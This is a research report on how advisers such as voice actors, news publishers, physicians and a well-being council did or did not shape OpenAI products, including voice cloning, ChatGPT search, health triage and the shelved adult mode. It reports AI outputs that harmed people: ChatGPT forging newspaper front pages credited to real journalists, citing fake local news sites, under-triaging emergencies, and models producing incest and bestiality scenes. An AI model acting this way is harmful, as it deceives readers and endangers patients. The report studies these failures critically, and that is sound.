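The consent recording is a stronger safeguard than a contractual promise, because a customer who only has a clip of a newsreader cannot easily produce the recording. The speaker must read one of OpenAI's set sentences, available in sixteen languages, and the upload fails if the speaker departs from the script.

In the consent sentence, a voice actor only confirms owning the voice and agrees that OpenAI may make a synthetic model of it. The sentence does not limit what the model may be used to say or for how long, and it does not mention payment. An actor who wants such limits has to get them from the customer in a separate contract.

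OpenAI also lets all its developer customers create a voice from a written description. This feature requires no recording of a person, so the rules about consent don't limit its use, though OpenAI tells customers not to ask for an imitation of a named person. One of its sample descriptions is "a calm, reassuring adult voice for a customer support assistant". A company that wants such a voice doesn't need to copy or hire an actor, so the feature could matter more than cloning to actors who make their living from routine narration.

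OpenAI's published accounts do not connect any of these rules to anyone's advice. The consent recording is a check that the company itself had recommended in March 2024. By then, OpenAI was also already in the habit of limiting releases. It restricted the model to a single use in September 2023 because of the new risks, and chose "another limited release" two months later. When it withheld voice copying, it cited its voluntary safety commitments and said the risks were especially prominent in an election year.

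Competition would have pushed OpenAI to offer voice cloning to more customers. The AI company xAI lets customers clone a voice in its online console from a clip of up to 120 seconds, and reserves only automated access for enterprise customers. OpenAI has probably given up some business by being more selective. Fear of fraud and bad publicity could explain that choice as easily as advice from the entertainment industry.

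Both the decision to withhold Voice Engine and the rules of the later service rate as "no change found" rather than "change with rival causes", because OpenAI has not disclosed what its advisers wanted.

### What publishers contributed to ChatGPT search

The second consultation, with news publishers, had a more visible effect. Publishers had an interest in how AI search would work because a reader who gets the answer from a chatbot may never visit the newspaper's site. Google's search engine is the main source of visitors for many publications, according to The Media Leader's *OpenAI seeks to reassure publishers over SearchGPT*. Owen Meredith, chief executive of the News Media Association, a British trade body, had warned that Google's AI-written summaries could discourage people from clicking on links. He also complained that Google had developed its changes to search "without consultation,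 transparency, permission or reward" for the material's owners.

In July 2024, OpenAI gave a small group of users and publishers a search prototype, described in *SearchGPT Prototype* (2024). OpenAI said it had built the prototype in partnership with publishers and was still seeking their feedback. Answers named their sources in the text and linked to them, and a sidebar listed more links. Publishers could manage how their sites appeared. They could also refuse to let OpenAI train models on their content and still show up in search results.

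Three months later OpenAI put the feature into ChatGPT. In *Introducing ChatGPT search* (2024), it said it had "carefully listened to feedback" from its publisher partners and named fourteen of them, including the Associated Press, Reuters, News Corp, Le Monde and the Italian group GEDI. The post did not tie any particular feature to that feedback. OpenAI was more specific in a Bloomberg report, *OpenAI brings search features to ChatGPT in challenge to Google* (Ghaffary, 2024), where it credited publishers' feedback on how the chatbot decides which articles are most relevant, the length of summaries and the use of quotations.

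These decisions matter to newspapers because the choice of articles determines who gets a link, and a long summary gives readers less reason to follow it. The talks also came early enough to affect the product, since OpenAI had said in July that the prototype was temporary and that it would carry only the best features into ChatGPT. So this was a pre-release consultation combined with early access.

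OpenAI has not explained what changed, though. It did not say whether summaries became shorter or longer, or how it had selected articles before the publishers commented, so the grade for relevance, summary length and quotations is "claimed change".

The origin of the in-text attribution and the publisher controls is harder to trace. Both were in the July prototype, which OpenAI said it had built with publishers, but it did not identify either feature as a publisher request. OpenAI also had its own reasons to include them, since links let users check an answer and an opt-out helps a company that is defending copyright suits.

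The choice of advisers also limits what the consultation can show. Ghaffary reports that OpenAI prepared for search by signing licensing deals with publishers, including News Corp, Axel Springer, Time and Le Monde. Such publishers were suppliers as well as advisers. Several of their executives gave approving quotes for the announcements, and Le Monde's chief executive, Louis Dreyfus, said the partnership let his newspaper test innovations at an early stage. A publisher with a contract may get a better hearing than a small local paper that writes to a feedback address, but it also has less reason to complain in public if OpenAI ignores it. Neither announcement mentions reporters' unions or freelance journalists, whose interests differ from those of the companies that sell their work.

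In July 2024 OpenAI acknowledged that publishers wanted to know how their content performed in AI search, and promised to use its prototype to learn more and share its findings. The following January, OpenAI (2025) described its past year with news organisations as one of "listening to their feedback, and building solutions together". In May 2025 Tom Rubin, its chief of intellectual property and content, spoke to publishers at a congress in Poland. He alluded to early signs that news was popular in ChatGPT search but shared no data, according to *OpenAI content boss on Google 'ten blue links'* (Tobitt, 2025). More than nine months after OpenAI's promise, publishers were still waiting for figures that only the company could provide.

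OpenAI also missed its target date for Media Manager, a promised tool that would let creators identify their works and say whether OpenAI could use them for training. It announced the tool in May 2024 and aimed to have it in place by 2025. Publishers could already opt their own websites out of training, but this does little for photographers and illustrators whose pictures appear on other people's sites. Those creators most needed Media Manager, and they had no licensing deals they could use to press OpenAI for it.

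Even so, OpenAI gave its publishers more say than Google did, if Meredith's complaint was fair. They saw a prototype and could stay out of the search results. Ghaffary also reports that OpenAI said search would not favour the publishers it had deals with. But the publishers evidently had no say in whether ChatGPT should use news reporting to answer questions at all.

### Does ChatGPT choose good sources?

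A test by the American broadcaster NPR in October 2026 suggests that ChatGPT often fails to tell newspapers from imitations, which it ought to do well if publishers' advice on relevance had a lasting effect. NPR asked it about competitive races for the House of Representatives, and about half of its responses (19) cited at least one article from a network of sites made to look like local news. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026) summarises the findings.

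Asked in one case which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and linked to the *Kalamazoo Beacon*. NPR found that the site had published 16 stories, all about McCann, but could not find out who ran it. The site labelled its articles as news in its code and described itself as reporting on Kalamazoo and the surrounding region. A local editor would probably have recognised the fake quickly, but ChatGPT had to judge the site from its text and code.

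Other tests in the same months suggest that chatbots generally have similar weaknesses. In September, Reporters Without Borders complained that ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini were using material from RT and Sputnik, two Russian state outlets under European sanctions (Euronews, *RSF denuncia che ChatGPT, Claude, Grok e Gemini usano RT e Sputnik*, 2026). The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake content and false claims circulating online. Multiple models repeated misinformation, both before and after the charity published its corrections. Publishers therefore can't be sure that a chatbot will use an accurate article once they publish it.

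NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge the false claims. The two NPR results are compatible, because a chatbot can recognise a well-known falsehood in a question and still rely on an unfamiliar website that looks like a newspaper.

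These tests are weak evidence of whether the 2024 consultation worked, because they took place about two years later, after OpenAI had replaced the model behind the original feature. ChatGPT might have cited even more fake newspapers without the publishers' advice. To find out, a researcher would need to run the same questions on versions of the search feature from before and after OpenAI acted on that advice, and OpenAI has published no such comparison. The tests do show that whatever the publishers contributed has not been enough to make ChatGPT judge sources reliably.

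### Forged front pages

By late 2026 another OpenAI product, ChatGPT's image generator, was affecting newspapers, and there is no sign that OpenAI asked them about it this time. NewsGuard tested the generator by requesting newspaper front pages that carried false stories, and published the results in December as *Le nouveau générateur d'images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* (2026).

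*ChatGPT ha creato 33 false prime pagine su 36 richieste* (Tremolada, 2026) reports a NewsGuard test in which ChatGPT produced fake front pages for 33 of 36 requests, or 92%. NewsGuard used 18 false claims that had already circulated and been debunked, six each for Italy, Germany and France. It made each request in both English and the country's language. ChatGPT complied with all 12 requests for Italy, 11 of 12 for Germany and 10 of 12 for France.

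NewsGuard's requests did not name a newspaper, but ChatGPT used a real one every time, most often *La Repubblica* (eight times), *Le Figaro* (seven) and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* (six). It also put real journalists' names on 16 of the pages. One fake *Repubblica* page reported that Giorgia Meloni, the Italian prime minister, had announced that American military bases in Europe would close, and credited articles to two of the paper's real writers. Some pages carried invented advertisements for real companies.

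Tremolada cautions that the 92% measures how often the generator complied, and that finding out how many people would believe the images would take a different test. But the images can harm newspapers even when readers doubt them. A fake front page can circulate in a private chat without any link, so a reader who doubts it has to search the newspaper's site or archive. The journalists named on it may have to deny articles they never wrote.

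OpenAI had anticipated part of this problem in its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report from September, which warned that the model's greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes of real people, places or events. The report described filters that check a request before the model draws anything and then check the finished picture. In OpenAI's own tests of the main version, only 0.35% of prompts designed to produce forbidden political images resulted in one that would have reached the user.

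That figure and NewsGuard's 92% are not directly comparable, because the prompts were different and OpenAI judged the results against its own policies. The gap may exist because the tests covered different kinds of images. OpenAI's categories include political images and fabricated depictions of real people, but the card does not mention forged newspapers. When NewsGuard asked for comment, OpenAI replied that its rules forbid using its tools to deceive or impersonate others, and that it acts when it finds violations. A fake *Repubblica* would seem to break those rules, but the filters did not block it.

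The card does not mention consulting news organisations. It does mention work with industry and civil society on marking images as AI-generated, which OpenAI does with hidden metadata and an invisible watermark. Neither helps someone who only looks at a front page on a phone. By the time NewsGuard published, OpenAI had released a newer version, announced on 4 November in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), so the September card may not describe the version NewsGuard tested.

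No consultation is known to have taken place, so there is no advice to assess. The problem is not unique to OpenAI. NewsGuard found that Google's Nano Banana Pro would produce a fake CNN broadcast announcing that a study had proved vaccines cause autism. In *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) of the Brennan Center for Justice, an American policy institute, describe repeating their spring tests on six image generators that October. They found real safety improvements at only one company.

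OpenAI also had a specific warning before the front-page test. In October, NewsGuard reported in *Le nouveau générateur d'images d'OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) that the company's new image generator produced pictures supporting false claims about candidates in the American midterm elections in 80% of cases. OpenAI could also have consulted newspapers through publishers it already knew. *La Repubblica*, the paper that ChatGPT forged most often, belonged in 2024 to GEDI, one of the fourteen publishers whose feedback OpenAI said it had used for search.

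## What have doctors changed in health chatbots?

OpenAI has involved doctors in its health products for longer, and in much greater numbers, than it is known to have involved publishers in search. More than 260 physicians have worked on its health answers, and they have very probably changed what ChatGPT tells people about their symptoms. It is much less clear whether any of them has changed when, or to whom, OpenAI released a product. The company opened its main health feature to the general public months later than planned, but it did not attribute the delay to physicians in its announcements.

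### How a doctor's judgement becomes a score

Most of this work is expert labelling. The best-documented example is HealthBench, a set of 5,000 test conversations with 48,562 scoring criteria, which OpenAI published in May 2025. HLTH (2025) reports that OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians from 60 countries, who covered 26 specialties.

A language model wrote most of the conversations from situations the physicians listed, according to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for AI. OpenAI filtered out unrealistic or irrelevant conversations, then had physicians write a checklist for each remaining one. The model under test replies to the user's last message, and another model, GPT-4.1, marks the reply against the checklist. According to TechRound, a criterion can earn up to 10 points or carry a penalty for misleading the user, and each conversation gets a score between 0 and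 1.

Suppose a 58-year-old man writes that his chest has felt tight for half an hour and asks whether an antacid will help. One model tells him in one plain sentence to call an ambulance, while another writes several careful paragraphs and suggests seeing a doctor if the tightness hasn't passed by morning.

| Invented criterion | Points | Short reply | Long reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to call an ambulance now | 10 | 10 | 0 |
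| Lists warning signs, such as pain in the arm or jaw | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Explains that heart trouble can feel like indigestion | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Uses plain words | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Advises waiting to see whether it passes | −8 | 0 | −8 |
| Total, out of a possible 20 | | 12 | 2 |
| Score | | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Without the penalty, the long reply would have scored 0.50, almost as much as the reply that might save the man's life. The physician who sets the points therefore decides whether a model that misses an emergency loses a little or nearly all of its score.

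OpenAI had several physicians validate a set of 34 criteria for the most critical behaviours, such as sending people to emergency care. These criteria apply to 3,671 of the conversations. In Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, a researcher who works on MedHELM, another medical benchmark, called physician-written criteria for each reply "a very good way to do such evaluations".

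OpenAI explains the testing in more detail than the training. Its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how physicians review sample answers, identify failures and set out ideal behaviour. Their feedback becomes scoring criteria, which researchers use to find a model's weaknesses. OpenAI also trains its models specifically on health and can then score them again. By June 2026, its network of 260 physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 answers, an average of roughly 2,700 each.

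Scoring criteria only add or subtract points for what a reply says. A physician who believes a chatbot shouldn't advise on chest pain at all can give ten points to a reply that says "call an ambulance", but can't use a criterion to keep the product off the market.

### Answers to people in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI reported changes to how ChatGPT responds to people who may be suicidal, psychotic or too attached to the chatbot. It estimated that in a given week 0.15% of users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

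OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners supported the company's work on ChatGPT's replies. Some wrote ideal replies, analysed the model's own or rated the safety of replies from different models. Others gave "high-level guidance and feedback on our approach", which goes beyond labelling and could count as consultation. OpenAI also wrote guides to good and bad model behaviour in sensitive conversations, had outside experts review its definitions, and used the guides to train and test the model.

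It measured the results in three ways.

| Type of conversation | Estimated fall in poor replies in everyday use | Fall in poor replies found by clinicians | Acceptable replies in automated tests, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | About 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

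The clinicians found smaller improvements than OpenAI estimated for everyday use, but the two columns are not directly comparable. The clinicians judged more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations and compared the new model with GPT-4o, while OpenAI's everyday estimates use an August version of GPT-5 as the baseline. The clinicians' figures depend least on OpenAI's own graders. By those figures, poor replies to difficult conversations were still at least about half as common with the new model as with GPT-4o.

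Clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable in only 71% to 77% of comparisons. That is higher than the 50% or so expected if two people each approved half the replies at random, but far from a settled professional standard. In roughly one case in four, clinicians wanted different things, so someone had to choose which view the model would follow, and OpenAI controlled the training.

The clinicians' effect on these replies counts as a "claimed change", though the evidence for it is fairly strong. OpenAI described the clinicians' tasks and published before-and-after measurements. But it did not publish its guides as they were before the clinicians commented, so outsiders can't separate the clinicians' contribution from that of OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI says the clinicians "validated" its choice to start with psychosis and mania, which suggests that on this point they endorsed an existing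 plan.

There is no sign that doctors affected a decision to release a model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company had acknowledged at GPT-5's launch that it was still working on better tests for mental and emotional distress. OpenAI deployed the improved version on 3 October, when the public was already using the model. Clinicians may have more effect on later releases, since OpenAI promised to add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. But the announcement did not set a minimum score for release.

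### What physicians contributed to ChatGPT Health

On 7 January 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, a separate space within ChatGPT where users could connect their medical records and apps such as Apple Health. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) said that more than 260 physicians had given feedback on model outputs over 600,000 times in two years. It said their work had shaped both what Health could do and how it responded, including how urgently it told people to see a clinician and how it explained things without oversimplifying.

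All of OpenAI's examples of physicians' influence concern the chatbot's replies. OpenAI gave no example of a feature that physicians had added or removed, and it did not credit them with the privacy rules or the decision to connect medical records. The physicians' influence on the replies is again a "claimed change".

ChatGPT was also answering medical questions well before this. By January, over 230 million people a week were asking it about health and wellness, and the new product added their records to a service they already used. According to OpenAI's dates, its work with the physician network began around the start of 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT launched. That was too late for the physicians to advise on whether a general chatbot should give health advice at all.

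### An independent test of its advice

OpenAI said physicians had shaped, among other things, ChatGPT Health's advice on how urgently to seek care. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, tested that advice within days of the launch and reported the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026, *Nature Medicine*). They wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and another that added findings such as blood results. They also varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced a barrier such as lack of insurance, and whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms. This produced 16 variants of each of the 60 descriptions, and 960 replies in total.

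Three physicians had used clinical guidelines to decide the right level of urgency for each case. Half of the cases had a single right answer, and ChatGPT Health did best on those of medium urgency.

| Right advice | Replies | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% |

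ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor within a day or two in 33 of its 64 replies to emergencies (51.6%). It also told 83 of the 128 people who could have stayed at home to see a doctor, but sent none of them to an emergency department.

The emergency figure comes from only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one reply the chatbot noted that the patient's carbon dioxide was rising, an early sign of failing breathing, but then explained it away. When the researchers tested it on strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and a torn aorta, it made no such error in 128 replies. The 51.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health missed emergencies in general, but it is good evidence that the chatbot had trouble with conditions that are dangerous because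 of how they will develop.

The researchers also checked when ChatGPT Health displayed a banner with the number of a suicide helpline. It appeared for only 4 of 14 descriptions of suicidal thoughts. In one case, where the patient had a specific method in mind, the banner appeared in all 16 variants that gave only symptoms, but in none when the researchers added normal blood results. Users might add such results by connecting their medical records, as the product invited them to do.

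### OpenAI's reply and a second look

OpenAI objected to the method. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The company said it had built the chatbot for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, according to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026). The Mount Sinai test required the chatbot to choose one of four options and did not let it ask questions.

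A separate group in Australia examined that objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026). ChatGPT Health was unavailable there, so they tested general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. With one asthma case of their own, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to choose a lettered answer, and in all 25 when it could write freely.

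But when they ran the Mount Sinai cases themselves, letting the models write freely did not help. On the four emergency descriptions, six models' advice was not urgent enough in 17% of replies in the original format and 50% of free-text replies. All of the free-text errors were recommendations to get care the same day, which the scorers counted as "within 24 to 48 hours" because that was the nearest option. Many free-text replies also included advice to go to hospital if a particular sign appeared. A patient could act on that advice in a real conversation, but it cannot earn credit in a single-message test.

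OpenAI was therefore right that the format affects the result, but the replication doesn't show that ChatGPT Health was safe. It also doesn't address the problem with the banner, which the Australian group did not test. Doctors disagreed about the standard here too. In 15 of the hardest cases, an independent physician chose an urgency level within the Mount Sinai range only six times.

The replication also allows a rough comparison with other companies' models. On the basic version of all 60 descriptions, ChatGPT Health gave acceptable advice in 80.0% of cases, while the general-purpose models from Anthropic and Google did so in 80.8% to 85.8%. The test didn't show that labelling by OpenAI's physicians gave ChatGPT Health an advantage in judging urgency. It could have missed one, because ChatGPT Health ran on a smaller model, and Anthropic and Google may also have had clinicians grade answers.

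Newer models appear to do better. In July 2026 Ashley Alexander, OpenAI's vice-president for health products, said that its latest models recommended emergency care more than 99% of the time when they should. She was citing the company's own evaluations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. An outside test of questions about breathing problems, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, found that ChatGPT-5.5 gave insufficiently urgent advice in 4 of 50 high-risk cases, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. ChatGPT's error rate of 8% is still well above the rate of less than 1% that Alexander's figure implies.

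### Why the wider launch took until July

If clinicians delayed any of OpenAI's health launches, it was probably ChatGPT Health. In January the company admitted a small group from a waiting list and said it would open the product to all users "in the coming weeks". The wider release came on 23 July, more than six months after the announcement, and was limited to adults in the United States.

OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) does not explain the gap. It says physicians "extensively tested" the product before release, but not whether their findings delayed it. The clearest link to safety is OpenAI's statement to Medical Economics in March that it was still working on safety and reliability before a broader rollout. By then the Mount Sinai team had publicly argued that such tools should pass outside safety tests for emergencies before widespread release. John Mafi, a physician at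 the University of California, Los Angeles, wanted a controlled trial first.

The launch came later, as those doctors had wanted, but OpenAI had not consulted them and had other reasons to wait. It redesigned the product after finding that people with access held more than 70% of their health conversations outside the space set aside for them. The July version can use connected records anywhere in ChatGPT, with the user's permission. OpenAI had also bought Torch, a start-up that combines medical records from different sources, and had released stronger models in the meantime.

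The delay is a "change with rival causes" if the outside critics count as advisers. For OpenAI's own physicians, the grade is "no change found", because nobody has published what they advised about the launch. OpenAI credits the redesign to early users rather than to doctors.

Waiting also protected patients less than it might seem to, because anyone outside the trial could still describe an asthma attack to the ordinary chatbot. OpenAI mainly held back the connection to medical records. Mount Sinai's press release *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) said that about 40 million people a day were using ChatGPT Health. Medical Economics gives that figure for health questions in ChatGPT as a whole, which is more plausible because ChatGPT Health had a waiting list.

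In July a man in Florida sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's advice had delayed his treatment for a blood clot in the lung. Fierce Healthcare reports that he and the group representing him asked the court to stop ChatGPT Health from operating until independent evaluators found it safe, which is the condition the Mount Sinai doctors had wanted. Asked about the case, Alexander said that treating chatbots as the only explanation for medical decisions was an oversimplification.

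### Individual doctors and the profession

OpenAI recruited its physicians as individuals. The company does not mention consulting a medical association or a nurses' organisation in its announcements about the distress changes and ChatGPT Health. Physicians who grade replies represent only themselves, whereas an association could ask its members for their views and publish the results.

One such body, the American Academy of Family Physicians, did comment after the event. Its *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* drew attention to the Mount Sinai results and the chatbot's "significant limitations" in sorting patients by urgency. Family physicians have a practical interest in the less alarming half of those results, because they have to find the appointments when a chatbot sends people with a sore throat to a doctor.

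Nurses and emergency staff see other effects of chatbots. Rosemarie Aznavorian, a nurse and the chief clinical officer of a healthcare staffing firm, told Medical Economics that patients arrive having consulted ChatGPT and can be dismayed when the diagnosis differs. HealthBench scores the reply a patient receives, so it does not measure the extra work the reply creates for clinics and emergency departments.

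Doctors may also have views about competition from chatbots. OpenAI had physicians answer typical health questions in writing, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and asked a separate panel of physicians to compare their answers with the models'. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant, a model available to free users, above the physicians. The result partly reflects the test, which did not include examining a patient. OpenAI's physicians had also spent two years teaching the company what doctors like to see in a written answer. Still, doctors are helping to improve a product that can do part of their job. OpenAI says ChatGPT supports medical care and does not replace it. A medical association might have wanted to negotiate what that means in practice, such as whether a chatbot should offer to book an appointment with the patient's own doctor.

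## Did mental health advisers stop ChatGPT's adult mode?

The advisers probably didn't stop adult mode on their own. In January 2026 all eight members of a council that advises OpenAI on well-being reportedly opposed its plan to let ChatGPT write erotica for adults. OpenAI told them it would go ahead, kept working on the feature for about two months, and put it on hold indefinitely in late March. By then investors and staff had objected too, engineers were struggling to build it safely, and the company was cutting back on consumer products.

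The council commented on a planned product, whereas the clinicians who worked on ChatGPT's replies to people in distress mostly judged the wording of those replies. The plan, the advice and the outcome are all on record or in press reports, but it is hard to know what OpenAI would have done without the advice.

### A council without a veto

OpenAI introduced the group on 14 October 2025 in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). Most of its members study how technology affects mental health. David Bickham of Boston Children's Hospital studies young people and social media, and Mathilde Cerioli of the non-profit everyone.AI studies how AI affects children's development. Munmun De Choudhury is a computing professor at Georgia Tech. Tracy Dennis-Tiwary, a psychologist at Hunter College, designs digital games for mental health, and David Mohr of Northwestern University studies technology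 for treating depression and anxiety. Robert K. Ross, a former paediatrician, ran a large Californian health foundation. The other two were Sara Johansen and Andrew Przybylski, who by June 2026 no longer appeared on OpenAI's list of members.

OpenAI chose these advisers as individual experts, not to represent a professional body. Belanger (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included* that none of them specialised in preventing suicide, although a lawsuit had recently accused ChatGPT of becoming a teenager's "suicide coach".

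The council's job was to advise, ask questions and help define healthy interactions with AI, through regular check-ins and meetings. OpenAI kept the final decision, writing that "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". It credited members with influencing smaller decisions. Before the council formally existed, some of them had helped OpenAI decide which parental controls to build first and had shaped the tone of its messages to parents of teenagers in distress. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026), OpenAI also credited the council and its physicians with work on a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. The update does not mention adult mode.

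### From promise to hold

A few hours after OpenAI introduced the council, chief executive Sam Altman wrote on X that ChatGPT would allow "erotica for verified adults" from December. He said OpenAI had mitigated "the serious mental health issues" and could safely relax most restrictions. The remark was unplanned and surprised OpenAI's press team, according to Semafor's *OpenAI reverses policy to allow erotica on ChatGPT* (2025). The council had held one introductory session the week before, and no account of it mentions erotica. By the English courts' standard, OpenAI asked for advice late, because Altman had already promised the product for December.

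| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 14 October 2025 | OpenAI introduces the council; Altman promises erotica for December | Public statements |
| December 2025 | OpenAI moves the launch to the first quarter of 2026 | An executive's remarks to reporters |
| January 2026 | The council objects unanimously; OpenAI intends to proceed anyway | Wall Street Journal report |
| Early March 2026 | OpenAI postpones the launch without a new date | OpenAI spokesperson |
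| Mid-March 2026 | OpenAI expects to launch in about a month | Wall Street Journal report |
| Late March 2026 | OpenAI puts the feature on hold indefinitely | OpenAI, to the Financial Times |

OpenAI has not published the January advice. Outsiders know of it only through the Journal's report, which The Decoder summarised in *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. In the replies that other outlets quote, OpenAI defended its age check and its principle of treating adults like adults, but did not address the council's advice.

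OpenAI kept developing adult mode after the meeting. In February Android Authority found signs of a feature called "Naughty chats". OpenAI postponed the launch in March, saying it wanted to work on things that mattered to more users, such as ChatGPT's intelligence and personality, but it still planned to release adult mode, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'*. Later that month it gave the Financial Times a different reason, saying it wanted long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before making a decision. When AFP asked for more, a spokesperson said there was "nothing further to add" (AFP, *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot*, 2026).

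The hold was still in place in early September. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a column in a Brazilian newspaper, reported that ChatGPT still refused explicit requests and that OpenAI had neither cancelled the project nor set a launch date.

### What the advisers feared

According to the Journal, the council argued that erotica could foster unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, and that minors would find a way to access the erotica whatever OpenAI did to keep them out.

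The worry about dependence arises because ChatGPT, unlike a novel, can adapt to one person over months of conversation and is always available. One council member cited users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, and warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The warning implies that sexual intimacy would strengthen a bond that had already proved dangerous for some people. That is plausible, but the deaths involved a chatbot without an erotic mode, so they cannot show how much an erotic mode would add to the danger.

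OpenAI defended the policy partly on grounds of freedom. Altman compared it to the rules for R-rated films, which restrict children but let adults choose, and said OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Fortune, 2025). A spokeswoman later told the Journal that the chats would be closer to "smut rather than pornography", and that ChatGPT would encourage users to seek relationships in the real world. The film comparison addresses the council's concern about minors better than its concern about dependence, since adults can become dependent too.

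OpenAI's age-prediction software at times misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, and around 100 million people under 18 were using ChatGPT each week. If that rate held across all of them, the software would have classified 12 million minors as adults. Not all of them would have looked for erotica, and some might have failed a further check, but one in twenty would still be 600,000 children a week.

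### Other reasons to stop

Before the council objected, OpenAI had already made the age check a condition of launch. Peters (2025) reported in *ChatGPT's 'adult mode' is expected to debut in Q1 2026* that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said in December that the company wanted to get better at predicting age before launching adult mode. The software, which OpenAI began rolling out in January, estimates whether someone is under 18 from how they use ChatGPT. Adults it mistakes for minors can regain full access by sending a selfie to an identity-checking service, according to LexisNexis, but minors it mistakes for adults have no reason to report the error.

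The 12% figure comes from insiders who spoke to the Journal. OpenAI replied that its software performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof (Engadget, *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*). A poor age check would have been enough to delay the launch, but it explains an indefinite hold less well, because OpenAI could have demanded proof of age from everyone who wanted erotica. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that the ChatGPT app's code referred to age verification for the feature. A dated launch standard giving the highest share of minors OpenAI would let through would show how much the age check's error rate mattered.

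The age check has since become more important to OpenAI. In August 2026, the company began placing anyone it estimated to be under 18 in a separate version of ChatGPT that does not talk about sex (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). Common Sense Media, an American children's advocacy group, noted that outsiders still did not know how well OpenAI detected teenagers who gave a false age.

Staff objections overlapped with the council's. The Journal reported that employees had warned of compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme content and the displacement of real relationships, and that some doubted the product fitted OpenAI's mission. One senior employee left over the issue and told the Financial Times that "AI shouldn't replace your friends or your family". Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy, also raised concerns about adult mode shortly before OpenAI dismissed her in early 2026.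 OpenAI says it dismissed her over an allegation of discrimination, not her objections. She calls the allegation "absolutely false", according to TechRadar.

These objections were probably not enough on their own, since OpenAI carried on for months despite them. But they make it harder to tell how much the council contributed, because a manager who worried about dependence in March could have got the idea from a colleague. Dated internal memos citing the council's advice would help.

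Investors had more influence over OpenAI than the advisers did. Two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". The Next Web suggests this may have been the decisive objection. OpenAI was facing at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and that same week it listed them among the main risks to its business in a document for investors. A rival company, xAI, had also just shown the risks of sexual content when people used its chatbot Grok to make fake nude images of real people, including children.

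Investor pressure alone could well have stopped adult mode. Altman had suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue, so investors who expected little revenue from it undermined much of the commercial case for launching it. But this explanation rests on anonymous accounts that give no dates. Board minutes or letters from investors could show whether the pressure increased between mid-March, when OpenAI reportedly still expected to launch, and the hold less than two weeks later.

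Engineers had trouble building the feature, according to two people who spoke to the Financial Times. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid erotica, and getting them to write it reliably was harder than expected. When engineers added sexual material to the training data, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were difficult to filter out. That would justify delaying the launch until the problem was fixed, but it does not explain why OpenAI wanted research on emotional attachment, which is unrelated to filtering. Comparing the adult model's safety test results with the pass mark would show whether it was close to ready.

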